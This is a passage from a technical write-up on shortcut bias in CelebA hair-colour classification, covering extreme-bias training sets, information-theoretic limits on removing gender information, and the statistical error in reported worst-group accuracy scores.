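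Gender can still cause errors in a classifier that combines it with hair color. In the training set, the odds of being blond are about 0.32 to 1 for a woman and 0.02 to 1 for a man, a ratio of 15. A classifier that has learned these odds needs much stronger evidence from the hair to label a man blond than to label a woman blond, so it will miss many blond men whose hair is a borderline shade. Non-blond women don't have a comparable problem, because the odds for women still favor the correct label.

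The two conflicting groups therefore differ in both class and size, and the task is difficult mostly because one class is rare and contains a very rare group.

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) compare their method with one that treats both conflicting groups alike. Their method trains an ERM network briefly, then trains a second network with the first one's mistakes repeated many times. The comparison method uses the true group labels to repeat all the conflicting images instead. It reached only 57.2% accuracy on the worst CelebA group, against 81.1% for their method, even though theirs had no group labels for the training images. They note that conflicting groups need not be the smallest groups or the ones with the lowest accuracy. The counts above suggest a further reason for the comparison method's low accuracy. Repeating the conflicting images adds about 52 non-blond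 women for every blond man, so more repetition lowers the share of blond images from 15% toward 2%.

### From TrainOri to TrainEx

To reach extreme bias, Li and colleagues removed both conflicting groups from the original training set, TrainOri:

1. Start with the 162,770 training images.
2. Remove the 71,629 non-blond women and the 1,387 blond men.
3. Keep the other 89,754 images, which are 22,880 blond women and 66,874 non-blond men.

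In the resulting set, TrainEx, every woman is blond and no man is, so H(Y|A) = 0.

Li and colleagues also built 16 sets between the two, each with all 89,754 aligned images and a different share of the conflicting ones. The next table gives the bias strength when both conflicting groups shrink by the same factor.

| Conflicting images kept | Non-blond women | Blond men | All images | H(Y\|A) in nats |
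|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (TrainOri) | 71,629 | 1,387 | 162,770 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 35,815 | 694 | 126,262 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 7,163 | 139 | 97,056 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 716 | 14 | 90,484 | 0.04 |
| 0% (TrainEx) | 0 | 0 | 89,754 | 0 |

Removing half of the conflicting images hardly changes the bias strength, so spacing the training sets evenly by the share of conflicting images kept gives many sets with nearly the same H(Y|A) and few with strong bias. It is better to choose the H(Y|A) values first and then calculate how many conflicting images to keep.

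H(Y|A) also depends much more on one conflicting group, non-blond women, than on the other, blond men. Removing only the blond men, the group on which ERM does worst, would lower it from 0.36 to 0.32, while removing only the non-blond women would lower it to 0.07. Two training sets with the same H(Y|A) can thus contain very different numbers of blond men, so a paper should give the four group counts along with the bias strength.

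Besides being more biased than TrainOri, TrainEx has 45% fewer images, and its share of blond images is 25% rather than 15%. On Adult, a set of census records used to predict income, Li and colleagues avoided the difference in size by giving every training set 7,076 records. On CelebA, one could train another ERM network on 89,754 images drawn at random from TrainOri. Any drop in accuracy from using this subset would come from its smaller size, since the bias is unchanged.

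### Balanced test sets

Li and colleagues built two smaller, balanced test sets from the official one, which has 54 non-blond women for every blond man. The first, called Unbiased, has 720 images, 180 from each of the four groups, because the official set has only 180 blond men. The second, called Bias-conflicting, consists of the 360 images of blond men and non-blond women in Unbiased.

The 720 images include every blond man but fewer than 2% of the non-blond women in the test set. Two laboratories that follow the same sampling procedure will therefore test on different women unless they share the list of images. Measuring accuracy within each group on all 19,962 test images and averaging the four results avoids this problem. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) reports this average as equal-group accuracy. It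 estimates the same quantity as accuracy on the 720 images, although the 180 photographs of blond men are still too few for a precise estimate.

Bias-conflicting accuracy should likewise be the average of the accuracies on blond men and non-blond women. Blond men make up 1.8% of the 9,947 bias-conflicting test images, so a classifier that got every blond man wrong and every non-blond woman right would score 98% if the images were pooled, but 50% if the two accuracies were averaged.

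### Smaller sets with a chosen bias

Some researchers first balance the two hair classes. The version in *HSFM* keeps all the blond training images, 12,426 non-blond women and, if the classes are exactly equal, 11,841 non-blond men. Balancing makes hair color harder to guess without knowing gender, so H(Y|A) rises to 0.56 even though the bias is no weaker. Knowing gender now removes 0.13 nats of uncertainty about hair color, twice as much as before, and the odds of being blond are still about 15 times higher for women than for men.

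*HSFM* also includes a much smaller set called CelebA*. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 images from each conflicting group, and its validation and test sets have 100 images per group. Non-blond women are as rare as blond men in this training set, so the two conflicting groups pose the same kind of problem, as they do in Colored MNIST.

For a symmetric set of this kind, with a share p of aligned images, the bias strength is

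H(Y|A) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

CelebA* has p = 0.98 and a bias strength of 0.10 nats. Each aligned group can have at most 22,880 images, the number of blond women, and each conflicting group at most 1,387. Using all of these gives 48,534 images with p = 0.943 and a bias strength of 0.22 nats. Keeping only 231 images in each conflicting group gives p = 0.99 and a bias strength of 0.056 nats. With no conflicting images, the set becomes a version of TrainEx with equal classes. This design discards most of the photographs (CelebA* uses about 6% of the training images), but it separates the effect of the bias from that of the rare class.

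### Heavy makeup as the target

Researchers also use CelebA's *HeavyMakeup* attribute as the target, again with gender as the bias attribute. In the whole dataset, Li and colleagues count 118,165 images of women, 78,156 of them with heavy makeup (66%), and 84,434 images of men, 234 of them with heavy makeup (0.28%). The odds of heavy makeup are about 700 times as high for women as for men, compared with 15 times for blond hair.

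H(Y|A) does not reveal this difference. For heavy makeup it is 0.38 nats, slightly higher than the 0.36 for blond hair, so on this scale the makeup task looks less biased. The uncertainty that gender removes gives a better comparison across targets:

| Training data | H(Y) | H(Y\|A) | Removed by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, TrainOri | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Blond hair, equal classes | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
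| Heavy makeup, all images | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Blond hair, TrainEx | 0.57 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Blond hair, CelebA* | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Knowing gender reduces uncertainty about hair color by more nats in CelebA* than in TrainEx, even though CelebA* still has exceptions to the link between the two. This is because the classes in CelebA* are equal in size, so there is more uncertainty to begin with. The bias is extreme only when H(Y|A) = 0, meaning that gender fully determines hair color in the training set.

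In the makeup task, gender alone does give a useful guess: "heavy makeup" for women and "none" for men. The rule of thumb from Nam and colleagues and the direction of the correlation therefore give the same set of conflicting images. But the rare group is even smaller than in the blond-hair task. If the 234 images of men with heavy makeup are spread evenly over the dataset, the official test set contains about 23 of them, and each one changes that group's accuracy by more than four points. A balanced test set would have fewer than 100 images. Wu and colleagues also found that annotators disagree about heavy makeup more often than about blond hair.

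## What a fully biased training set rules out

TrainEx, the CelebA training set without bias-conflicting images, contains no woman without blond hair and no man with it. Li and colleagues proved a limit on what a network can learn from such a set if its features must not reveal gender:

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A) + H(Y|A)

The left side is the information that the features Z contain about the target, here hair color. The right side is the information Z contains about gender plus the bias strength H(Y|A). Li and colleagues call the left side the best attainable performance because the last layer cannot add information about the target that is missing from Z.

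### The proof

The bound follows from three facts about information:

1. Features reveal at least as much about the target and the attribute together as about the target alone: I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,A).
2. The information about the pair splits into two parts: I(Z;Y,A) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;Y|A). The last term is what the features reveal about the target to someone who already knows the attribute.
3. Nobody can learn more about the target than was uncertain to begin with: I(Z;Y|A) ≤ H(Y|A).

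Replacing the last term in step 2 with its maximum from step 3 gives the bound. The proof assumes nothing about the network, the images or the training method.

In the toy set of 100 photographs, where 80% of the women and 20% of the men are blond, features that copy the hair color reach the bound exactly, with 0.693 nats on the left and 0.193 + 0.500 = 0.693 on the right. Features that copy the gender label have 0.193 on the left and 1.193 on the right, so a high bound does not make the features good. Li and colleagues likewise say that ERM keeps plenty of information about the attribute and still fails under strong bias.

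Under extreme bias, H(Y|A) is zero, so the bound becomes I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;A). Features that contain no information about gender then contain none about hair color. This also follows without the bound, because hair color is then a function of gender, and anything independent of gender is independent of every function of it. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) had already given the case in which target and attribute are identical as an example.

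### How much room CelebA leaves

On the original training set, TrainOri, H(Y|A) is 0.36 nats, so features with no information about gender can contain at most 0.36 of the 0.42 nats of information about hair color. On TrainEx, such features can contain no information about hair color.

The true limit on TrainOri is lower than 0.36. Zhao and colleagues derived it exactly for two-valued labels, assuming that the image determines both of them:

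maximum of I(Z;Y) when I(Z;A) = 0: H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

Here Δ is the share of women who are blond minus the share of men who are blond, 24.2% − 2.0% = 22.2%. With H(A) = 0.68, the limit is 0.42 − 0.15 = 0.27 nats.

The formula holds because features that do not reveal gender must take each value equally often among women and men. One value can mark 2.0% of each gender as blond, and another can mark 75.8% of each as not blond. The remaining 22.2% of each gender must share a value, although all of these women are blond and none of these men are. Guessing hair color in these images therefore means guessing gender. The best guess is "blond", which is wrong for the men in this group, who make up 9.3% of all images.

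The same calculation gives the figures below for the smaller training sets. The accuracies are the highest possible on photographs distributed like the training set.

| Conflicting images kept | H(Y\|A), the bound | Exact limit | Best accuracy without gender information | Always "not blond" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (TrainOri) | 0.36 | 0.27 | 90.7% | 85.1% |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.22 | 82.4% | 81.3% |
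| 10% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 76.5% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| 0% (TrainEx) | 0 | 0 | 74.5% | 74.5% |

When the training set includes a tenth of the conflicting images (more than 7,000 photographs), a network that removes gender completely can beat a constant answer by only 0.2 points, so complete removal is nearly useless well before the bias becomes extreme.

Li and colleagues discuss two similar limits found earlier in fairness research. Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon proved that if a classifier's answers are independent of a protected attribute, its total error across the groups cannot fall below a minimum. Suppose a classifier labels the same share s of women and men in CelebA as blond. Its error rate is at least |24.2% − s| for women and |s − 2.0%| for men, so the two rates total at least 22.2 points. On TrainEx they total at least 100 points.

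According to Li and colleagues, Tosca Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every task if it allows a non-constant classifier. The proof uses the task of predicting the protected attribute itself, which is a case of extreme bias. It does not settle whether a fair representation exists for a particular task. Li and colleagues' bound also covers features that keep some of the attribute information.

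### A hair classifier and a gender classifier look the same

All these limits concern information in the training set, but the test that matters uses balanced images. The argument in this part follows from the definitions, not from an experiment.

A classifier that has learned hair color perfectly and ignores everything else about the face is always right on a balanced test set, where its features contain no information about gender. On TrainEx, the same features determine gender completely, because everyone with blond hair is a woman and everyone else is a man. I(Z;A) therefore has its maximum value, H(A) ≈ 0.57 nats, and the bound still holds, since 0.57 ≤ 0.57 + 0. Under the bound, a method can still learn hair color on TrainEx, but not with features that contain no gender information there.

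Zhao and colleagues also proved that if features Z keep all the information about the target Y, then I(Z;A) is at least I(Y;A). That minimum is 0.06 nats on TrainOri and 0.57 on TrainEx. The same limit applies to Colored MNIST. If each digit has one color in the training set, anyone can infer the color from a network's features, even if the network reads only gray digits.

A feature can hold no information on TrainEx and still be useful elsewhere. For example, a feature that equals 1 for blond men and 0 for everyone else is constant on TrainEx, so I(Z;A) and I(Z;Y) are both zero. On a balanced test set, a classifier that answers "blond" when the feature is 1 and "not blond" otherwise would be right 75% of the time. Li and colleagues' statement that no classifier can outperform a random guess applies to images distributed like the training set. It also applies in practice to a last layer fitted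 on TrainEx, which never receives the value 1 during training and so cannot learn which label goes with it.

In TrainEx, the hair label determines the gender label and vice versa, so I(Z;Y) and I(Z;A) are equal for any set of features Z. Li and colleagues estimated I(Z;A) on this training set at 0.57 nats for ERM and 0.55 to 0.57 for six bias-removal methods, and concluded that none of the methods removed the bias effectively. That conclusion is probably right, because no method classified more than 34% of the bias-conflicting test images correctly. But the estimates do not support it, because a perfect hair classifier would also have scored 0.57. A much lower value would not be a success either, because the features would have lost the same amount of information about hair.

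Li and colleagues describe a trade-off in which removing more of the bias lowers the best attainable performance. On TrainEx the two quantities in this trade-off are one number. Zhao and colleagues offer a test for whether features could be improved, which flags them as suboptimal if

I(Z;A) / I(Y;A) + H(Y|Z) / (Δ · H(A)) > 1

On TrainOri this test rejects features that copy gender and accepts features that copy hair color. On TrainEx the left side is exactly 1 for every feature, so the test accepts them all.

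The same identity explains why a penalty on I(Z;A) cannot point a network toward hair. Kim and colleagues minimize the classification loss plus λ · I(Z;A). With the best possible last layer, the classification loss is H(Y|Z), which equals H(Y) − I(Z;Y). On TrainEx the whole objective becomes

H(Y) − I(Z;Y) + λ · I(Z;A) = H(Y) − (1 − λ) · I(Z;Y)

If λ is below 1, any features that fully reveal the label are optimal, whether they encode hair or gender. If λ is above 1, the best features reveal nothing. No value of λ favors hair over gender. Li and colleagues observed that under very strong bias the methods stayed accurate but left I(Z;A) high. They suspected that the methods give more weight to the accuracy term, which would correspond to λ below 1. In practice a network only approximates the objective, so its errors may still push it toward hair or gender.

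### Four rules that fit the same labels

Hair color and gender are only two of the rules that fit TrainEx. A rule that depends on just these two properties must answer "blond" for blond women and "not blond" for the other men, but its answers for the two missing groups are free. That leaves four rules:

| Rule for answering "blond" | Non-blond women | Blond men | Accuracy on a balanced test | Accuracy on conflicting images |
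|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Not blond | Blond | 100% | 100% |
| Woman | Blond | Not blond | 50% | 0% |
| Blond hair and woman | Not blond | Not blond | 75% | 50% |
| Blond hair or woman | Blond | Blond | 75% | 50% |

All four make no mistakes on TrainEx, and more images of the same kind would not distinguish them. In a Colored MNIST with one color per digit, 90 combinations of digit and color are missing from the training set. A rule could assign any of ten labels to each missing combination, so 10⁹⁰ rules fit the training data.

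Researchers call such a task underspecified. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) also uses the example of cows and camels, where the label of a single cow in the desert would be enough to determine whether the classifier should go by the animal or the background.

Without bias-conflicting examples, the outcome depends on which rule is easiest for the network to learn. Lee and colleagues removed all the conflicting images from several training sets, and ERM's accuracy on the worst group varied widely. It was 7.0% on Waterbirds, where the network evidently relied on the background, and 71.9% on a CelebA task with wavy hair as the target and high cheekbones as the bias attribute. Good results under extreme bias are therefore possible, but they may occur because the intended rule happens to be the easiest to learn.

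Methods that give more weight to rare groups have no examples to upweight in a fully biased training set, because those groups are empty. On the same version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 47.1% for Group DRO and 26.5% for the method from *Just Train Twice*, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

### What can settle the ambiguity

A method can succeed reliably only by using something besides the labeled training images. It can use knowledge about the features, as converting the digits to gray does. Lee and colleagues show a subtler way. They trained two classifiers on images that join a handwritten digit to a picture of a car or truck, where each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. They then drew heat maps of the region each classifier relied on. One map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle, so a person who knew the task could choose between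 the classifiers with one training image.

Labels for the bias attribute, gender, add no information for the TrainEx images because they can be inferred from the hair labels. They become useful when they are available for other images, in which hair color doesn't determine gender.

Extra images of that kind can help even without any labels. Lee and colleagues proceed in two stages:

1. They train one network with two output layers, or heads. Both must classify the labeled training images correctly. On unlabeled images from the target distribution, a penalty pushes the two heads toward statistically independent answers.
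2. They obtain labels for a few images on which the heads disagree most, usually 16, and keep the head that gets more of them right.

On the Waterbirds set without conflicting images, this method reached 82.4% on the worst group. On a CelebA task with heavy makeup as the target and big lips as the bias attribute, it reached 73.5%, against 23.0% for ERM. On the wavy-hair task it reached 67.1%, below Group DRO's 83.7%. None of the four CelebA tasks used blond hair, so these figures do not apply to TrainEx.

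The unlabeled images must contain exceptions to the training-set rule. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that accuracy should be at chance level if the target and shortcut always go together in these images too. They found that the method of Lee and colleagues works best when the shortcut is right for half of the unlabeled images, while D-BAT, a similar method that trains a second classifier to disagree with the first, works best when the shortcut is always wrong. At other shares, either method could lose up to 30 points of accuracy. Switching from the best choice of architecture and pretraining to the second best could also lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

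Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, try to weaken the assumption about the share of exceptions. ACE needs only a lower limit on how often two candidate rules disagree, and trains the classifiers to disagree on the images where they already differ most. A wrong limit still hurts performance, and when they set it to 0.5, ACE did poorly on data where the rules disagreed less often than that.

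CelebA's validation images would be a natural source of exceptions for TrainEx. Of the 19,867 photographs, 8,717 (44%) break the TrainEx rule linking hair and gender. Only 182 of these show blond men, so a method that expects both kinds of exception to be equally common would be wrong. For such data, Daniels and colleagues use a variant of ACE that does not fix the share of each kind.

### The necessary condition

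Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *SABAF*, turn the need for something extra into a formal condition. Suppose a method is to remove as much of the attribute as possible and also keep as much information about the target as possible. According to them, this requires what they call a Universal distribution, a joint distribution of images, targets and attributes with two properties:

- Taken separately, the images, the targets and the attributes are each distributed as in the training data.
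- H(Y|A) is above zero.

The idea is that hair color and gender are different concepts, so there must be some population in which gender does not fully predict hair color. This condition can hold even if the training set contains no exceptions and no one has labels for the other population. Li and colleagues distinguish between a distribution with labels for both target and attribute, one with attribute labels only, and one with no labels. They focus on attribute labels because one set of gender labels can serve many tasks, while every new task needs its own target labels.

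A positive H(Y|A) is necessary but far from sufficient. In TrainOri, H(Y|A) is 0.36, yet the formula of Zhao and colleagues limits gender-free features to 0.27 of the 0.42 nats of information about hair. Features can drop all the gender information and keep all the hair information only if Δ = 0, meaning that blond hair is equally common among women and men.

The formal definition also does not require the labels to be true. Randomly assigning hair and gender labels to the TrainEx photographs, in the original proportions, would meet every requirement. Under the definition as written, then, a Universal distribution always exists and the condition excludes nothing. If the labels must be true, no Universal distribution exists, because the photographs must be distributed as in TrainEx, where every blond person is a woman, so H(Y|A) stays at zero. The condition makes sense only if the extra images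 may differ from the training images.

In their CelebA experiments, Li and colleagues add either FFHQ, another collection of face photographs, or computer-generated faces, with gender labels but no hair labels. They use these extra faces to train a filter that redraws a face with its gender made neutral and everything else preserved as far as possible. Then they pass the TrainEx photographs through the filter and train an ordinary classifier on the result. The extra faces matter because a filter trained only on TrainEx cannot separate the parts of an image that relate to gender from those that relate to hair.

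With the extra faces, accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images rose from 33.9% to about 48%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The estimate of I(Z;A) on the training set fell from 0.57 to about 0.46 nats. I(Z;A) and I(Z;Y) are equal on TrainEx, so if the estimates are accurate, the features also lost about a fifth of their information about hair color there. Even so, the classifier recognized hair color better on the balanced test set.

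## Choosing scores and knowing their error

Li and colleagues' ERM network, trained on the extreme training set TrainEx, correctly classified 66.11% of the balanced test images but only 33.89% of the bias-conflicting ones. Papers report both of these figures, and several others, as a network's accuracy, but each measures something different and has its own margin of error.

### Five ways to add up accuracy

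Let a_g be a classifier's accuracy on the n_g test images in group g, n the total number of test images, and G the number of groups.

- Average accuracy: Σ_g (n_g / n) · a_g
- Unbiased accuracy: (1/G) · Σ_g a_g
- Bias-conflicting accuracy: the mean of a_g over the conflicting groups only
- Worst-group accuracy: min_g a_g
- Gap: average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy

Half of the 720 balanced test images are aligned and half are conflicting, so unbiased accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two halves. The ERM network's unbiased accuracy was 66.11% and its accuracy on conflicting images was 33.89%, so its accuracy on aligned images must have been 2 × 66.11 − 33.89 = 98.33%. Averaged over five training runs, it correctly classified 354 of the 360 aligned images and 122 of the 360 conflicting ones.

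The other three scores depend on how those 122 correct answers divide between blond men and non-blond women, which can't be determined from the two published figures. The table shows three possible divisions. The last two columns apply them to the official test set of 19,962 images, assuming 98.33% accuracy on both aligned groups.

| Blond men | Non-blond women | Unbiased | Bias-conflicting | Worst group | Average | Gap |
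|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67.8% | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 82.5% | 82.5 |
| 33.9% | 33.9% | 66.1% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 66.2% | 32.3 |
| 67.8% | 0% | 66.1% | 33.9% | 0% | 49.9% | 49.9 |

A paper that prints the accuracy and size of every group lets readers calculate all five scores.

### What the average hides

A classifier that mislabels all 180 blond men in the official CelebA test set but makes no other mistakes has an average accuracy of 99.1%. Raising accuracy on blond men from 40% to 90% would add only 0.45 points to the average. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, call overall accuracy on CelebA unreliable because the test groups are so unequal in size.

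Three recent papers list nearly the same average accuracy for ERM on CelebA but very different worst-group accuracies. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists 95.1% on average and 62.6% on the worst group. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 94.9% and 47.7%, and *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) lists 95.5% and 44.6%.

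Park and colleagues state that they aim to minimize the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. The gap alone is not enough to compare classifiers, because one classifier can have a smaller gap than another and still be less accurate on both measures. In the table by Jo and colleagues, the method from *Correct-N-Contrast* has an average accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, a gap of 1.1 points. SSA, a method that infers the missing group labels, has 92.8% and 89.8%, a gap of 3.0 points.

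### Estimating I(Z;A)

I(Z;A) has no simple count behind it, because the features Z are hundreds of continuous numbers per image. Li and colleagues estimate it with MINE, a method that trains a second network, the critic T, on this formula:

I(Z;A) ≈ max_T { E_joint[T(z,a)] − ln E_shuffled[e^T(z,a)] }

The procedure has four steps:

1. Pair each image's features z with its true attribute label a. These are the joint pairs.
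2. Shuffle the labels among the images, which destroys any link between z and a.
3. Train the critic to give high values to true pairs and low values to shuffled ones.
4. Report the value that the formula reaches.

If the features on TrainEx reveal gender completely, the best critic gives a true pair the value ln(1/p(a)), which is 1.37 for women and 0.29 for men, and gives a mismatched pair a very low value. The estimate's first term then averages 0.57 and its second is ln 1 = 0, so the estimate is 0.57 nats, the maximum on this set.

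The formula is exact with a perfect critic and unlimited data, but neither is available in practice. The second term averages an exponential, so a few pairs with large T can dominate it and make the estimate noisy. *ML-PWS* (2025) explains that this noise also enters the gradients that train the critic, which makes training unstable when samples are few. An imperfect critic gives too low a value, but using a larger one does not fix this. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) reports no gain in accuracy from deeper critics on images, text or simulated data. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* (2024), MINE failed entirely on a test built from MNIST digits when its critics were large. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which estimates were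 significantly too low on data far from a normal distribution.

The table by Li and colleagues contains direct evidence of such errors. For BCL, one of the six existing bias-removal methods, it lists 0.56 ± 0.07 nats over five runs, where ± is one standard deviation. Five values no higher than the possible maximum of 0.57 cannot average 0.56 and vary that much, so at least one run must have produced an estimate above that maximum. The same is true of three of the other methods. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 nats between methods, which the table also expresses as 1.75% or 3.51% less bias, are therefore meaningless.

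A steadier check is to train a classifier to predict gender from the features, as Izmailov and colleagues do. If its average log loss on new images is L, then I(Z;A) is at least H(A) − L, apart from sampling error. With equal numbers of women and men, H(A) is 0.69 nats, so a loss of 0.20 means the features contain at least 0.49 nats of information about gender. Measuring the loss on a balanced test set also separates gender from hair color, which no estimate on TrainEx can do.

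### One blond man is worth 0.56 points

The 180 blond men are a sample from all the photographs of blond men that the test could have used. If the classifier's true accuracy on such photographs is a, the accuracy measured on n of them has a standard error of

√(a · (1 − a) / n)

With 180 photographs and 90% accuracy, the standard error is 2.24 points, so the 95% interval is ±4.4 points (1.96 standard errors). At 45% accuracy, about the level of ERM, the interval is ±7.3 points. Each photograph changes the score by 0.56 points. The next table gives the interval for each score when every group has 90% accuracy.

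| Score | Test images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average | all 19,962 | ±0.4 |
| Unbiased, balanced sample | 720 | ±2.2 |
| Unbiased, mean of the four group accuracies | all 19,962 | ±1.2 |
| Bias-conflicting, balanced sample | 360 | ±3.1 |
| Bias-conflicting, mean of the two group accuracies | 9,947 | ±2.2 |
| Worst group, if it is the blond men | 180 | ±4.4 |

Throwing away most of the test set to balance it nearly doubles the error of unbiased accuracy.

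The intervals assume that the photographs are independent. If several show the same man, a classifier will tend to get all of them right or all of them wrong, and the true interval is wider. With three photographs per man and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, ±4.4 points becomes ±5.5. Wrong labels add further error. CelebA has too few photographs of blond men to narrow the interval to ±1 point, which would take about 3,460 of them, while the whole dataset has 1,749.

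The worst-group score also has a downward bias, because it is the lowest of several noisy numbers. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, calculate that the minimum over four equally good groups falls about one standard deviation below their mean. They derived this for coverage, the share of images for which a set of predicted labels includes the right one, but the argument also holds for accuracy. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% on all four groups would have an average worst-group score of 87.7% on the 720 balanced images. On the official test set, where only the blond men are a small group, its score would average about one point below its true accuracy. The bias is almost zero for a classifier that is clearly worst on blond men, so the score slightly penalizes methods that make the groups equally accurate.

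### The margins that recent papers report

The next table compares the leading method in each of the three recent papers with its closest competitor on CelebA's worst group. For the papers by Jo and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, the competitors are limited to methods that use the same kind of group labels. For the paper by Park and colleagues, they include all listed methods. The last column gives the margin as a number of photographs, assuming blond men are the worst group.

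| Paper | Leading method | Closest competitor | Margin in points | Margin in blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | SCER, 91.4 ± 0.1 | ElRep, 91.4 ± 1.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Jo and colleagues | POTER, 90.4 ± 0.5 | SSA, 89.8 ± 1.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Luo and colleagues | SAGE, 85.7 ± 0.3 | MaskTune, 78.0 ± 1.2 | 7.7 | 14 |

Park and colleagues print only their own 91.4% in bold, although ElRep, which penalizes large feature values, has the same mean. POTER, which gives more weight to training images that resemble a chosen reference set, leads by a single photograph. Neither result is enough to rank the methods.

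SAGE, which adds generated images to the training set, has a larger lead over MaskTune, which hides the image regions that a network relied on and then trains the network further. But if the two methods had been tested on separate samples of 180 men, the 95% interval for their difference would be ±7.9 points, slightly more than the lead.

Both methods are tested on the same 180 photographs of blond men, so a paired comparison is more sensitive than an unpaired one. It uses only the photographs that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. If the classifiers are equally good, each of these photographs is as likely to favor one as the other. The two-sided probability that five such photographs all favor the same classifier is 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.3%, and for six it is 3.1%. For a difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one trained classifier must therefore get at least six more photographs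 right than the other, a lead of 3.3 points, and the lead must be larger if the disagreements go both ways.

Few readers can make this comparison, because it requires the predictions for each image. Luo and colleagues copied their CelebA baseline scores from the original papers, and Park and colleagues did the same for ElRep. Anyone who runs a test should publish the predictions for each image along with the scores.

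### Training seeds and test images

The ± in these tables shows how much scores vary when researchers train several networks with different seeds and test them all on the same images. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the images. This variation is different from the error due to sampling test images. For the ERM network on TrainEx, the standard deviation of bias-conflicting accuracy over five seeds is 0.45 points, while the 95% interval from sampling 360 test images is about ±4.9 points.

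Let q_i be the share of training runs that get photograph i right. If errors on different photographs are independent, the variance of one run's score splits into two parts:

a(1 − a)/n = Var(q_i)/n + mean[q_i(1 − q_i)]/n

Averaging over K runs divides the second part by K but leaves the first unchanged. The ±4.4-point margin is therefore somewhat too wide for an average over many runs if they fail on different photographs, but correct if they all fail on the same ones.

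Octadion and colleagues fitted the last layers of their ERM and AFR networks with a solver that ignores the seed, so the standard deviation across seeds was zero in every setting. AFR gives more weight to images that the first network classified poorly. Results from their other methods varied across seeds. On CelebA, the standard deviation of worst-group coverage was 5 to 17 times as large across choices of calibration images, which are used to set the thresholds, as across seeds.

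Papers also use ± for different quantities. Li and colleagues report one standard deviation, Vitry and colleagues report the standard error over ten seeds, and *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) reports 1.96 standard errors over five CelebA runs. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, these conventions give ±1.0, ±0.32 and ±0.88. For a 95% confidence interval from only five runs, the factor should be 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives ±1.24.

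Holstege and colleagues handle seeds well by comparing each method with and without whitening on the same seed and calculating an interval for the difference. Whitening gives all directions in the features equal variance. On CelebA, it made no significant difference to any of three existing methods. However, the interval reflects only variation between seeds, as does the test Li and colleagues use to define a breaking point.

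### Matching the score to the question

Average accuracy shows how well a classifier would do on photographs mixed like the test set. Worst-group accuracy shows whether it fails any group, but it has the largest margin of error. Bias-conflicting accuracy most directly shows whether a classifier uses a shortcut. It should be reported with the accuracy on aligned images, because a classifier that reverses the shortcut gets every conflicting image right. I(Z;A) is the right score if the aim is to share features without revealing gender.

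On Colored MNIST with ten digits and ten colors, unbiased accuracy is usually a better score than worst-group accuracy. A test set of 10,000 images has about 100 images in each of the 100 digit-color groups. If a classifier's true accuracy were 90% on every group, its measured worst-group accuracy would be about 82% on average, because it is the lowest of 100 noisy estimates. The 95% interval for its unbiased accuracy would be ±0.6 points.

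Scores should appear in the same table only if they come from the same training images, test images and kind of network. On CelebA*, the small version in *HSFM*, each group has 100 test images, so one image changes a group's score by one percentage point. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* shrinks the images to 128 × 128 pixels and resamples the groups to chosen sizes. Li and colleagues train a ResNet-18 on CelebA, while Park and colleagues and Luo and colleagues use the larger ResNet-50.

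The same method name can refer to different procedures, even on the same dataset. Octadion and colleagues measured 75.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group for Group DRO, against a published 88.9%, but they retrained only the last layer and used a different evaluation set. Luo and colleagues list 88.3% in their main table for DFR, the last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues. A later table lists 62.8% for a simplified version that fits the layer once instead of averaging over several balanced samples. This 25.5-point difference is more than three times SAGE's lead over MaskTune.

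## Choosing methods and baselines

Group DRO needs the gender label of every one of CelebA's 162,770 training images. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) needs them only for the 19,867 validation images, and a few methods need none. Scores tend to rise with the number of labels a method uses, so a fair comparison is between methods that use the same labels. The phrase "without attribute labels" can mislead because it often refers only to the training set. JTT, for example, still needs labeled validation images for tuning, as Liu and colleagues point out.

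### Balancing the groups

The simplest use of attribute labels is to give each training image a weight that makes up for the size of its group:

w_g = n / (G · n_g)

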